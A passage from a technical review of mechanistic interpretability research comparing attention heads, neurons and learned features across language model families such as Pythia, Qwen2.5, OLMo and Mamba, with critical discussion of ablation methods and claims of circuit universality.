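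| Model | Value heads in model | Removed for IOI | Removed for induction | Removed for factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 144 | 5 | not testable | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 384 | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 48 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 56 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 112 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(The factual recall column uses facts that every model in the family knows.)

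The Qwen2.5 models needed fewer removals on every task, and the gap between families is larger than most differences within them. Qwen2.5-7B needed six removals for induction, while the much smaller Pythia-1.4B needed 22. Grouped-query attention (GQA), in which several query heads share keys and values, may cause this gap. If so, large models would be easier to study than researchers assume, because most current ones use GQA.

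### Is it GQA that concentrates the circuits?

According to Venkatesh, removing a value head disrupts every query head that shares it. That is six or seven query heads in these Qwen2.5 models and one in Pythia, so the number of removals is not directly comparable between the two families. Six removals can affect 36 query heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 42 in Qwen2.5-7B, more than the 22 and 28 removed from the larger Pythia models.

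Counting removals as a share of all value heads changes the results substantially. For induction, the share is 6% in Pythia-1.4B and 3% in Pythia-6.9B, compared with 4%, 11% and 5% in the Qwen2.5 models. For IOI, removing 0.5% or less of the heads eliminates 80% of performance in the two larger Pythia models, while the same loss requires removing 1–2% in the Qwen2.5 models. Only factual recall still shows a clear difference in the expected direction. Venkatesh labels heads by their query-head number, so six removals may affect fewer than six value heads. Neither way of counting is obviously right, but a finding about concentration should hold under both.

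Most of the single-head results also involve the first layer, which Venkatesh numbers 0. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7B, the most important head for both IOI and factual recall is in that layer. These tasks have little in common, so the model may depend on this head for nearly everything. As a control, Venkatesh removed a random middle-layer head, which did no damage. This comparison shows that the first-layer head is unusually important, but not that it has a role in IOI.

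Two other studies suggest that some first-layer heads are generally important. In *Sparse Growing Transformer*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) disabled four heads in Qwen3-0.6B, three in the first layer and one in the second, chosen because they spread their attention widely. The model's score fell from 50.5% to 18% on general-knowledge questions and from 32% to 7% on school mathematics. Disabling random sets of three or four other heads lowered the general-knowledge score by at most 5 points. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) removed five random first-layer heads from OLMo 1B, which lowered the model's score by an average of 57.5 percentage points on a task of continuing sequences such as days of the week. A better control for Venkatesh's result would be to remove the same head and measure the loss on ordinary text.

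In the two smaller Qwen2.5 models, removing the top head made them prefer the wrong name in the IOI task. This could be a specific effect of losing that head, or a sign of broader damage to the model. The wrong name appears twice in the sentence and the right one only once, so a badly damaged model that still tends to repeat words from the prompt could make the same mistake.

Performance on Venkatesh's IOI test was also weak. Pythia-1.4B's logit for the right name was only 0.41 above that for the wrong one, making the right name about 1.5 times as likely. On Xu's prompts, the smaller Pythia-1B had a difference of 4.0, making the right name about 55 times as likely. Venkatesh's prompts or scoring may therefore have captured little of the models' ability. Pythia-160M did worse than chance on the induction test, although Xu's earlier study found that it has a weak induction ability that depends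 on two heads.

The factual recall results have problems of their own:

- The Pythia models completed sentences, while the Qwen2.5 models answered questions, so the prompts differed as well as the models.
- For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the table of results gives one removal, but the text says that the model needs eight.
- For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the text attributes a 97.2% loss of accuracy to removing one value head in the first layer. The corresponding table gives the same figure for removing all the attention heads in that layer.
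- Pythia-6.9B needed 93 removals on the shared facts but only four on the full set of facts it knows. Changing the facts thus made more difference than changing the family did on some tasks.

Venkatesh treats the last result as evidence that Pythia's circuits are less stable than Qwen2.5's, whose top heads were the same for both sets of facts. Qwen2.5's top heads would also be the same if the first-layer head were needed for every fact and every task. Venkatesh also reports a sudden transition in Qwen2.5's factual recall, but three model sizes are too few to establish one.

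Even without these problems, the study would compare only two families. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 also differ in training data, tokeniser and training recipe, and says a controlled experiment would need matched models trained with and without GQA. Venkatesh still calls GQA the simplest explanation. This explanation is plausible because GQA creates shared parts that multi-head attention lacks. However, the results support only the narrower claim that removing a value head does more damage in these Qwen2.5 models than removing a head does in these Pythia models.

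### One task, three kinds of head

Xu compared three models with about a billion active parameters each. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary (dense) transformers. OLMoE 1B-7B is a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion parameters. It uses only eight of the 64 experts in each layer per token. OLMo and OLMoE have a similar basic design and draw on the same source of training data, DCLM, while Pythia differs in both. Comparing OLMo with OLMoE is therefore the closest the study comes to changing only the architecture.

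For the IOI task, Xu used attention patterns to look for previous-token heads, induction heads, name movers and S-inhibition heads. Xu counted a head as a name mover if it attends mainly to the right name just before the model answers, and as an S-inhibition head if it attends mainly to the repeated name at that point. Xu then replaced the outputs of each group with their averages and measured how often the right name was still the model's top choice.

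| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Five name movers | +7 (random: +2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (random: −9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (random: −0.5 ± 5.1) |
| Five S-inhibition heads | −33 (random: −4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (random: −6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (random: −10.6 ± 13.5) |

The changes are in percentage points, and the figures in brackets give the mean and standard deviation for ten sets of five random heads from the same layers. Xu had described the effect of OLMo's S-inhibition heads as infinitely specific after comparing it with only one random set, which happened to improve OLMo's score. With ten sets, the effect is about five times the random one. The largest effect in the table, from Pythia's previous-token heads, has no ten-set control, but general damage is an unlikely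 explanation for it because removing the same heads did not reduce Pythia's accuracy on the greater-than task.

Previous-token heads have the largest effect in Pythia, S-inhibition heads in OLMo, and name movers in OLMoE. Xu concludes that the three models implement the same task differently, and that researchers should search for the circuit again in each new model.

Pythia's name movers have the expected attention pattern but not the expected effect. One of them attends to the correct name about 20 times as much as to the repeated one, a far higher ratio than any head in the other two models shows. Yet removing the top five name movers did not hurt performance. Xu suggests that earlier layers have already computed the answer and these heads merely attend to it.

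Pythia's name movers may still contribute to the task. Tigges and colleagues, who checked what heads write as well as where they attend, found working name movers in several sizes of Pythia. Xu checked only where heads attend, so the heads Xu removed could have included copy-suppression heads, which have the opposite effect. Removing a mixture of the two could leave performance unchanged. Backup heads could also have compensated. When Xu removed the name movers and the S-inhibition heads together, the score fell by 53 points and the model slightly favored the wrong name. Removing the S-inhibition heads alone lowered the score by 33 points. Name movers therefore seem to matter when the S-inhibition heads are missing.

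The three models may also have more in common than the table suggests. In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads hardly changed how often the right name ranked first, but it cut the gap between the two names' logits from 3.95 to 0.95. S-inhibition heads therefore affected IOI in all three models on at least one measure. Top-choice accuracy is a poor measure for OLMoE because the model often ranks an unrelated word above both names, even though it ranks the right name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts. For the same reason, the 26-point gain from removing its previous-token heads could reflect a change in how it ranks those other words.

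Differences in which heads matter most also don't prove that the algorithm differs. Either induction heads or duplicate-token heads can detect the repeated name in IOI, but only induction heads usually depend on previous-token heads. OLMo might therefore do the task without previous-token heads by using duplicate-token heads. This is a guess, since Xu did not test duplicate-token heads on this task, but it would fit with weak universality.

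#### Does GPT-2 fail the task?

Xu begins at a billion parameters partly because, according to the study, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters does not solve IOI. The right name was the model's top prediction on 13% of prompts and ranked above the wrong one on 57%, where guessing would give 50%. This is surprising because Kevin Wang and colleagues first described the IOI circuit in the same model. Their paper, *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), reports that the right name ranked above the wrong one in more than 99% of their examples.

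Both results could be accurate for the prompts used, but Xu's low score does not show that IOI requires a larger model, and it needs checking before anyone cites it for that claim. The choice of names may have lowered the score. Xu selected words that are single tokens for Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE, but does not report checking GPT-2's tokeniser, which may split some of them.

#### Three more tasks

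Xu repeated the comparison on greater-than, successor sequences, and a variable-binding task of the form "Anna lives in Paris. Tom lives in Rome. Anna lives in". The table lists the heads Xu identifies as most important in each case and the change in accuracy after removing them.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | previous-token, −82 | S-inhibition, −32 | name movers, −18 |
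| Greater-than | heads attending to the start year, −69 | heads attending to the start year, −1 | previous-token, −6 |
| Successor | heads chosen for self-attention, −38 | heads chosen for self-attention, −81 | previous-token, −58 |
| Variable binding | heads attending to the right city, −16 | previous-token, −32 | previous-token, −38 |

Xu says that no two of these twelve results have both the same main kind of head and a similar effect size. The last row seems to contradict this, because removing previous-token heads lowers OLMo's score by 32 points and OLMoE's by 38 on the same task. The successor results for OLMo are also less specific than they look, since all five heads are in the first layer, where removing random heads lowers the score by 57.5 points.

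In OLMoE, previous-token heads rank first on three of the four tasks. Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models of this size build more complex abilities on top of these heads, perhaps because the models' sparse feed-forward layers need a stable way to pass information between positions. But the greater-than task hardly supports this, since removing previous-token heads lowered OLMoE's margin between right and wrong answers by 2.21, compared with 2.33 for the heads that attend to the start year. Previous-token heads also rank first for variable binding in OLMo, which has no experts. The two models therefore differ clearly in the predicted direction only on the successor task. Xu presents the idea as a hypothesis and proposes testing it on other mixture-of-experts models, such as Mixtral.

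The variable-binding task also shows that a correction to how heads are selected can work in one model and fail in another. Pythia was right on only 49% of prompts, and removing the five heads that attended most to the right city raised this to 86%. Four of these heads mainly attended to the first token. After Xu excluded such heads, removing the next five lowered accuracy by 16 points, so those five did support the task. In OLMo, removing the five heads selected after the same exclusion had almost no effect, because some of the excluded heads also support the task. By Xu's criterion, about 78% of OLMo's heads attend mainly to the first token, compared with 54% in Pythia 1B and 68% in OLMoE. Removing heads individually identified the useful ones more reliably than the exclusion rule did.

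Each of the three models comes from a single training run. Xu's earlier study found that different heads performed induction in different runs of a small model, so a second run of Pythia 1B might also rely on a different kind of head for IOI. Until someone tests this, it is impossible to tell how much of the variation comes from model family and how much from chance.

### Number comparison in Qwen, Llama and Gemma

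Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, studied questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987? Answer:" in six models, all of which answered at least 98% correctly. They applied activation patching to pairs of questions with the two numbers swapped, moving one head's output from the question with the answer yes to the one with the answer no. The head's score is the fraction of the change in logits that this restores:

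$$\text{score} = \frac{z_{\text{patched}} - z_{\text{no}}}{z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}}$$

A score of 0.37 means that one head's output recovers 37% of the difference.

| Model | Layer of strongest head | Relative depth | Highest score | Second-highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 17 of 28 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 24 of 36 | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22 of 36 | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
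| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 of 28 | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Llama3-8B | 15 of 32 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Gemma2-9B | 25 of 42 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

In the Qwen models, the strongest heads seem to create the signal that one number is greater. Bhardia and colleagues plotted the residual stream along the two directions in which it varies most. Examples with the answers yes and no were mixed before the layer with the strongest head and formed separate groups after it. Adding the head's main output direction to the activations shifted the model's answer steadily towards yes or no, and often reversed it.

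The two groups were already apparent before the strongest head's layer in Llama (from layer 13) and partly apparent before it in Gemma (from layer 18). The researchers conclude that the strongest heads in these models amplify an existing signal, and that the computation is spread over more components.

The scores support the claim about spreading for Gemma but not for Llama. Llama's strongest head scores 2.6 times as high as its second-strongest, a larger gap than in any of the four Qwen models. Its highest score is also slightly above Qwen2.5-7B's. The evidence that Llama works differently therefore comes mainly from the plots. These show only two directions out of thousands, so the Qwen models' earlier layers could contain a signal that doesn't appear in the plots. Training a simple classifier on each layer would be a stronger test.

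The similarity among the Qwen models is also limited. In Qwen2.5-3B, one earlier head feeds the two strongest heads. One of these mainly supports a neuron that promotes "Yes", and the other mainly supports a neuron that promotes "No". Bhardia and colleagues say that this branching structure is consistent across all the Qwen models. Their tables show a strong connection from an earlier head in Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B, with effects of 0.15 and 0.25, but in Qwen3-4B the largest connection has an effect of 0.02 and does not start from the highest-scoring head. There is therefore good evidence that all four models have an important head at a similar depth, but weaker evidence that they share the rest of the circuit. Relative depth alone does not distinguish the Qwen family, since Gemma's strongest head is at almost the same depth as those of two Qwen models.

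The comparison also varies several factors at once. The Llama and Gemma models are the two largest, and both are instruction-tuned, while the Qwen models are not listed as instruction-tuned. GQA cannot explain the difference, because Llama 3 and Gemma 2 use it too. If their circuits are more spread out, as Bhardia and colleagues believe, GQA is not enough to concentrate a circuit in one or two heads.

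All six models relied on the same part of the question, the first digit of each number. Changing the information at those digits altered the answer in every model. This makes sense because the first digit usually determines which number is greater.

### The same text, different heads

Two larger comparisons also found that the same things in a task or text matter across models, but different heads handle them. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues studied retrieval heads, which find a relevant fact in a long text, in three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each model and each of eight tasks based on companies' annual reports, they ranked the retrieval heads, removed the top ones and measured accuracy on all eight tasks.

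Within each model, removing the heads for one task usually damaged other tasks as well, so the tasks share heads. The tasks whose heads did the most damage when removed varied a lot between models, and one model's results explained only 2–15% of the variation in another's. The tasks that suffered most were more consistent across models, with 18–59% of the variation shared. This consistency need not mean that the models use similar mechanisms, because some tasks may be harder and so suffer first from any damage.

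Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared 67 open models from 38 families, ranging from 0.27 to 117 billion parameters. They calculated how much attention each head gives each token on average, weighted by the size of what the head writes from that token. For head *h*, token *s* and a text of *n* tokens,

$$m_h(s) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} A_h(t,s) \, \lVert w_h(s) \rVert$$

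where $A_h(t,s)$ is the attention that position *t* gives to token *s*, and $w_h(s)$ is the vector the head writes from that token. Adding up the values over all heads gives a profile of the text, showing which tokens receive the most attention. Adding them up over all tokens gives a profile of the model, showing which heads contribute most.

The text profiles were very similar across models. Each model's profile had an average correlation of 0.87 with the combined profile of the others on the same document, and only 0.02 on a different document. The model profiles, by contrast, were nearly identical for two halves of the documents, with a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation between models of different architectures was only 0.37. The researchers grouped heads into ten bands of relative depth for both of these comparisons, so the 0.37 measures similarity in how attention is distributed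 over depth, not whether individual heads have counterparts.

Models from many families agree on which input tokens matter, but this is weak evidence that they share circuits. Maiorca and colleagues prove that, under smoothness assumptions, two models with nearly the same predictions must depend on their input tokens in similar ways. Good language models make similar predictions because they learn to predict similar text. They could therefore depend on the same tokens overall while using different heads and algorithms.

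Chen and colleagues found a closer match between individual heads in two models. They measured each head's attention entropy, which is low when a head concentrates on a few tokens and high when it spreads its attention widely. Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B both have 28 layers of 16 heads, and their maps of entropy by layer and head number were very similar, although the larger model's residual stream is twice as wide. LLaMA3.2-1B, which has 16 layers of 32 heads, had a different map. The researchers attribute the pattern to the number of layers and heads.

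That explanation is doubtful because head numbers within a layer are arbitrary, so two independently trained models should not match this way. If the match is real at the level of single heads, the two Qwen models may share something from their training, such as related starting weights. The similarity could also come mainly from the layers rather than from individual heads. Chen and colleagues judged the similarity by eye and did not report a measure of it. Shuffling the heads within each layer of one model and comparing the maps again would show whether head numbers matter.

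### Models without attention heads

Mamba is a language-model architecture with no attention heads, so researchers can look for its counterparts to transformer components only by function or by learned feature. It reads a text in order and keeps a running summary, or state, in each layer. In simplified form, the state after token *i* is

$$h_i = F_a(c_i) \circ h_{i-1} + F_b(c_i)$$

where $c_i$ combines information from the current token and the few before it, $F_a$ determines how much of the old state to keep, $F_b$ determines what to add, and $\circ$ means multiplying matching entries. The step that produces $c_i$ is known as a local convolution.

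*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) compares a 130-million-parameter Mamba model with Pythia-160M. Both models use the same tokeniser and were trained on the Pile, so this is a better test of architecture than most. They are also close in size, although Mamba has 24 layers and Pythia has 12.

#### Shared features

Wang and colleagues extracted features with sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to reconstruct a model's activations from a small number of active features. They ran both models on a million tokens and, for each Pythia feature *i*, found the Mamba feature whose activity correlated with it most strongly:

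$$\rho_i = \max_j \, \text{corr}(v_i, v_j)$$

Here $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the activities of the two features over all the tokens. The average best match was 0.74. For reference, the researchers also compared two Pythia models trained from different seeds, which gave 0.76, and two autoencoders trained on the same Pythia model, which gave 0.81. Changing the architecture therefore lowered the match only slightly more than changing the seed did. Individual neurons in Mamba and Pythia showed almost no similarity. Feature matches with RWKV, another architecture without standard attention, were similar but slightly lower.

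The comparison favours Mamba a little because Mamba has more candidates for the best match. Each layer has its own autoencoder with 24,576 features, so a Pythia feature has about 590,000 candidates in Mamba but only 295,000 in the other Pythia model. Searching from Mamba to Pythia halves the number of candidates, yet the matches were even better. Wang and colleagues attribute this to Mamba's larger share of simple features, which are easier to match.

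Simple features also make the average correlation of 0.74 harder to interpret. The best-matched features usually respond to a single token, such as one punctuation mark or word ending, and any model that reads the same text could have them. More complex features typically had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. A matched pair of these may represent the same concept with different strengths in different contexts, or two concepts that often occur together. Correlation cannot distinguish these possibilities, and the study did not test whether matched features have the same effect on the two models' outputs.

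Matched features tended to occur at the same relative depth. For example, a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers was most likely to match one around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. This suggests that both architectures build their representations in a similar order.

#### Induction by another route

Wang and colleagues also looked for the parts of Mamba that perform induction. They used random sequences in which a token A is followed by B and later appears again, so the model should predict B. They then replaced one part of the computation at a time with its value from a sequence containing a different token in place of B.

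Changing the state in layer 17 lowered the logit of B by 8 to 10, depending on how far apart the two copies of A were. Layer 20 had a smaller effect, and most other layers had very little. In layer 17, nearly all the relevant information entered the state at the token *after* B. The convolution had combined A and B there, so the state could store that B follows A. When A appeared again, the model used this to predict B.

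A transformer usually divides induction between a previous-token head and an induction head in a later layer. In Mamba, the convolution does the previous-token head's job inside the same layer that stores and retrieves the information. One-layer transformers could also perform induction when Olsson and colleagues mixed each token's key with the previous token's key. Induction therefore seems to need some way to link neighbouring tokens, but not necessarily a separate previous-token head.

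Mamba also stores the information one token later than necessary. The convolution could combine A and B at B's position, but the model combines them at the next one. Wang and colleagues saw the same delay in an early investigation of IOI and do not know why it happens. Their comparison of the two induction circuits is qualitative and covers only one Mamba model, so other training runs might not share the delay.

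Maiorca and colleagues measured how strongly small changes to each token would affect the predictions of Mamba and an RWKV model. These sensitivity profiles agreed with the attention profiles of transformers about as well as a transformer's own sensitivity profile did. This extends the finding about shared text profiles to models without attention, though, as before, similar predictions could be enough to explain the agreement.

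### Architecture or family?

A difference between models can be attributed to architecture with some confidence if the models share their training data and a known mechanism explains how the architecture produces the difference. Few of the findings meet both conditions.

| Difference | What else differed | What it can be put down to |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba links neighbouring tokens by convolution, transformers by a previous-token head | Same data and tokeniser, similar size | Architecture |
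| Mamba stores information one token late | Same data and tokeniser, but one Mamba model | Probably architecture |
| More first-token heads in OLMo than in OLMoE | Similar data and basic design, but one training run of each | Possibly the use of experts |
| Fewer removals needed in Qwen2.5 than in Pythia | Data, tokeniser, some prompts and what one removal affects | Family only |
| Different main heads for IOI in Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE | Data and design, with one run of each | Family or chance |
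| Number comparison in Qwen, Llama and Gemma | Data, size and instruction tuning | Family only |

Induction has the best evidence of surviving these changes, provided researchers define it by what the model does. Models in the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and OLMo families perform it with attention heads, and Mamba performs it without them. The evidence for IOI is less consistent. Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE all have heads with the expected attention patterns, but removing the same kind of head can destroy performance in one model and leave it intact in another.

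Testing whether GQA concentrates circuits would take only modest compute. Researchers could train a few dozen small transformers like those that Bali and colleagues trained, half with GQA and half without. This would separate the effect of GQA from that of the training data, as long as the ablations removed the same number of query heads from each model.

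## Do neurons, learned features and experts show the same pattern?

Most of the findings so far concern attention heads. Neurons, learned features and experts may not follow the same pattern, partly because the number of each depends on model size in a different way.

| Component | What sets the number | Pythia-160M | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | Layers × heads per layer | 144 | 1,024 |
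| Neurons | Layers × width of the feed-forward layer | 36,864 | 524,288 |
| Learned features | The researcher's choice | Any number | Any number |
| Experts | The developer's choice | None | None |

Between these two models, the number of heads increases about sevenfold and the number of neurons about fourteenfold. In Pythia-6.9B, only one or two heads would pass a cut-off of three standard deviations by chance, compared with about 700 neurons. Claims about neurons therefore need a stricter baseline than claims about heads.

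### Neurons that recur across seeds

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, tested whether individual neurons recur across GPT-2 models trained from five different random seeds. They ran 100 million tokens of text through the models and recorded each neuron's activity on every token. For each neuron in one model, they calculated its correlation with every neuron in another model and kept the highest value.

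With tens of thousands of candidates, some neuron will always match fairly well. As a baseline, the researchers mixed the neurons of each layer together at random, which roughly preserves the layer's information but removes the individual neurons, and looked for the best match again. A neuron's excess correlation is the difference between the two results, averaged over the set *M* of other copies:

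$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{m \in M} \left( \max_j \rho_{i,j}^{(m)} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{(m)} \right)$$

Here $\rho_{i,j}^{(m)}$ is the correlation between neuron *i* and neuron *j* of copy *m*, and $\bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{(m)}$ is the corresponding correlation for the mixed neurons. If a neuron's best matches average 0.85 and its baseline matches average 0.25, its excess correlation is 0.60. Gurnee and colleagues call a neuron universal if its excess correlation exceeds 0.5, and acknowledge that they have no principled reason for this cut-off. Both terms take the best match from the same number of candidates, so the test corrects for much of the advantage larger models have in finding a match.

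| Model | Neurons | Universal neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 36,864 | about 1,530 | 4.16% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 98,304 | 1,253 | 1.27% |
| Pythia-160M | 36,864 | about 460 | 1.26% |

(For GPT-2 Medium, the paper gives both the count of 1,253 and a share of 1.23%, which do not quite agree.)

The share of universal neurons falls by more than two-thirds from GPT-2 Small to GPT-2 Medium, but their number falls by only about a fifth. The larger model might therefore have a similar number of universal neurons and many more that vary between seeds. Size cannot fully explain the differences between models, because Pythia-160M has as many neurons as GPT-2 Small but less than a third as many universal ones. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that universal neurons may become rarer in larger models, but say that settling this would require larger models trained from several seeds.

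There are also fewer distinct roles than universal neurons, since many of the neurons are near duplicates. The researchers found 105 that respond to the marker at the start of a text, and others that respond to a single word, to a topic such as places in Canada, or to tokens that follow a comma. For 18 of the 26 letters, they found universal neurons that respond to the letter and, more weakly, to tokens that begin with it.

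Gurnee and colleagues also looked at what neurons write to the residual stream. Some neurons raise the logits of a related group of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, and others lower them. In all five copies of GPT-2 Medium, neurons that raise logits became more common from about halfway through the model, until neurons that lower logits outnumbered them in the last layers. Five Pythia models of 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. This is good evidence that the two roles persist across sizes, because it does not depend on finding matching neurons. However, the evidence comes from the neurons' weights, so it shows what they can write but not how much the models rely on it.

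*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) found that setting the outputs of universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions, but that doing the same to all the non-universal neurons changed them very little. The second result is surprising because, if more than 95% of neurons are non-universal, as in the table, GPT-2 would hardly need its feed-forward layers. Zeroing equal numbers of each kind, layer by layer, would give a more trustworthy result.

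### Neurons in models of different sizes

Two studies from 2023 compared neurons across model sizes. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) used probes, simple classifiers that detect a feature of the text from a model's internal activity, and limited each probe to *k* neurons. If a probe with *k* = 1 can tell French from other languages, a single neuron carries most of the information about whether the text is French.

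The researchers probed for more than 100 features in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On average, larger models represented features with fewer neurons, but individual features varied. Some gained a dedicated neuron as models grew, some split into finer features, and many stayed the same or changed without a clear pattern.

The number of neurons may explain some of the average trend. A one-neuron probe can use any of 2,048 neurons per layer in Pythia-70M and any of 16,384 in Pythia-6.9B. The researchers tested their probes on new text, which rules out neurons that matched the training text only by chance, but the larger model still has more neurons to choose from.

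Splitting can have the opposite effect and make a role seem to disappear. Suppose a small model has one neuron for French, while a larger one has separate neurons for French nouns, verbs and so on. A probe for French that uses only the noun neuron will make no false detections, but if nouns are 30% of French tokens, it will miss the other 70%. Its F1 score, the measure that Gurnee and colleagues used, is then

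$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.3}{1 + 0.3} \approx 0.46$$

The larger model would score worse on French despite representing it in more detail.

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) covered a wider range of sizes, from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, in the OPT family. The study recorded only whether each neuron was active. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. Larger models had more of these dead neurons, and more neurons that detect particular tokens. Smaller models had sets of neurons that mark ranges of positions in the text, whereas larger models represented position less explicitly. The role of position neurons may therefore weaken as models grow.

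Dead neurons make it hard to compare the share of neurons that play a given role. If 700 of a layer's 1,000 neurons are dead and 60 detect tokens, the detectors make up 6% of all neurons but 20% of the live ones. Adding more dead neurons would lower the first figure without changing the model's output.

### Do different kinds of task use different neurons?

Researchers have more recently asked whether models reserve whole groups of neurons for different kinds of task. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) distinguishes formal competence, getting the form of language right, from functional competence, using language to reason or act in the world. Humans use different brain networks for the two, and the paper argues that successful language models will need a similar division.

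*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a division in six instruction-tuned models of 24 to 123 billion parameters, much larger than most models in studies of attention heads. It used 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning.

For each task, the researchers wrote pairs of similar questions with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". They then estimated each neuron's importance as

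$$\text{attribution}_i = \left(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\right) \nabla_i \mathcal{L}$$

where the first factor is the difference in the neuron's activity between the two questions, and the second is how much a small change in that activity affects the model's preference for the right answer. A neuron scores highly only if it responds to the difference and also influences the answer. For each task, they kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which is 1,311 in the smallest model and 2,523 in the largest.

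The sets for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Overlap is again the number of shared neurons divided by the number in at least one of the two sets. With 1,311 neurons per set, tasks shared about 300 neurons within a domain and 76 across domains. Two random sets would share one or two, so the domains are far from fully separate.

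In the ablation experiments, Han and colleagues took the top neurons for one task and, while the model did another, set each neuron to the value it would have had on the alternative version of the question. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the tasks belonged to the same domain and by 2.5 when they did not. Each set of neurons served as a control for the others, which is stricter than comparing them with random neurons. The difference was clear for language, formal reasoning and physical reasoning. It was not statistically significant for social reasoning, where accuracy fell by 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 across domains.

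The size of these effects depends on the kind of ablation. Ablating with the alternative value does more damage than removing information would, because it pushes the model towards a wrong answer. When the researchers used average values instead in Qwen2.5-32B, the drop within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 points to 8.0, and the drop within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. Both were still larger than the drops across domains.

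Shared formats may explain some of the grouping. Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same prompt template, and all nine arithmetic tasks have numbers as answers. The researchers measured attribution at the last token before the answer, where neurons that prepare a certain type of answer are likely to matter. They checked whether similar wording could explain the result. Grouping tasks by shared neurons matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, while grouping them by prompt similarity scored 0.39 at best. This check compared only the prompts, so it doesn't test whether similar answers explain the grouping.

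#### What does "emerges" mean?

The title suggests that the division appears at some point, perhaps as models grow. Within the range of sizes tested, there is no sign of a trend:

| Model | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 11.1% | 3.2% | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4% | 2.6% | 4.8 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 13.9% | 2.3% | 5.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.7% | 3.3% | 3.5 |
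| Qwen2.5-72B | 14.2% | 3.5% | 4.1 |
| Mistral-Large-123B | 12.5% | 2.9% | 4.3 |

The ratio is higher in the larger of the two Mistral models and lower in the larger of the two Qwen models.

The only smaller model is GPT-2 Small, with 124 million parameters. Han and colleagues found little division in it apart from language, and they conclude that the division depends on a model's ability to do the tasks. GPT-2 answered both versions of a question correctly in 77% of language pairs, but in only 3–9% of pairs in the other domains, where chance is 25%. It usually preferred the same answer to both versions. The division therefore can't be tested in GPT-2 for these domains, so the results don't show that it is absent.

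The comparison is useful for the narrower purpose of testing whether the questions alone produced the four groups. If they did, GPT-2 should have shown the groups too. But the contrast is smaller than the paper claims. The paper describes GPT-2's effect as an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model, but by its own standardised measure the effect is 0.37 in GPT-2 and at least 0.68 in the others. GPT-2's ratio of overlaps, 2.67, is also not far below the lowest ratio in the table.

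The study included no models between 124 million and 24 billion parameters, and it did not follow any model through training. "Emerges" can therefore mean only that developers did not build the division in. To find out whether the division appears at a certain size, researchers could repeat the analysis on smaller Qwen2.5 models, using only tasks that all of them can do.

#### Formal and functional tasks

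*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) studied five base models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and found a much weaker division. It compared five formal tasks, such as subject-verb agreement and forming the plural of made-up words, with five functional ones, including IOI, greater-than and naming a country's capital. For each task, it found the smallest circuit that kept at least 85% of the model's performance.

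The median overlap between the circuits for two tasks was 0.15 when both tasks were formal, and 0.11 when both were functional or there was one of each. Formal tasks therefore did not share a distinct set of connections. Every circuit included all the feed-forward layers, and most of the connections common to all tasks ran between those layers.

A second measure gave a clearer division. The researchers kept one task's circuit intact, gave everything outside it the activity from an altered input, and tested the model on another task. The result is the circuit's faithfulness to that task:

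$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

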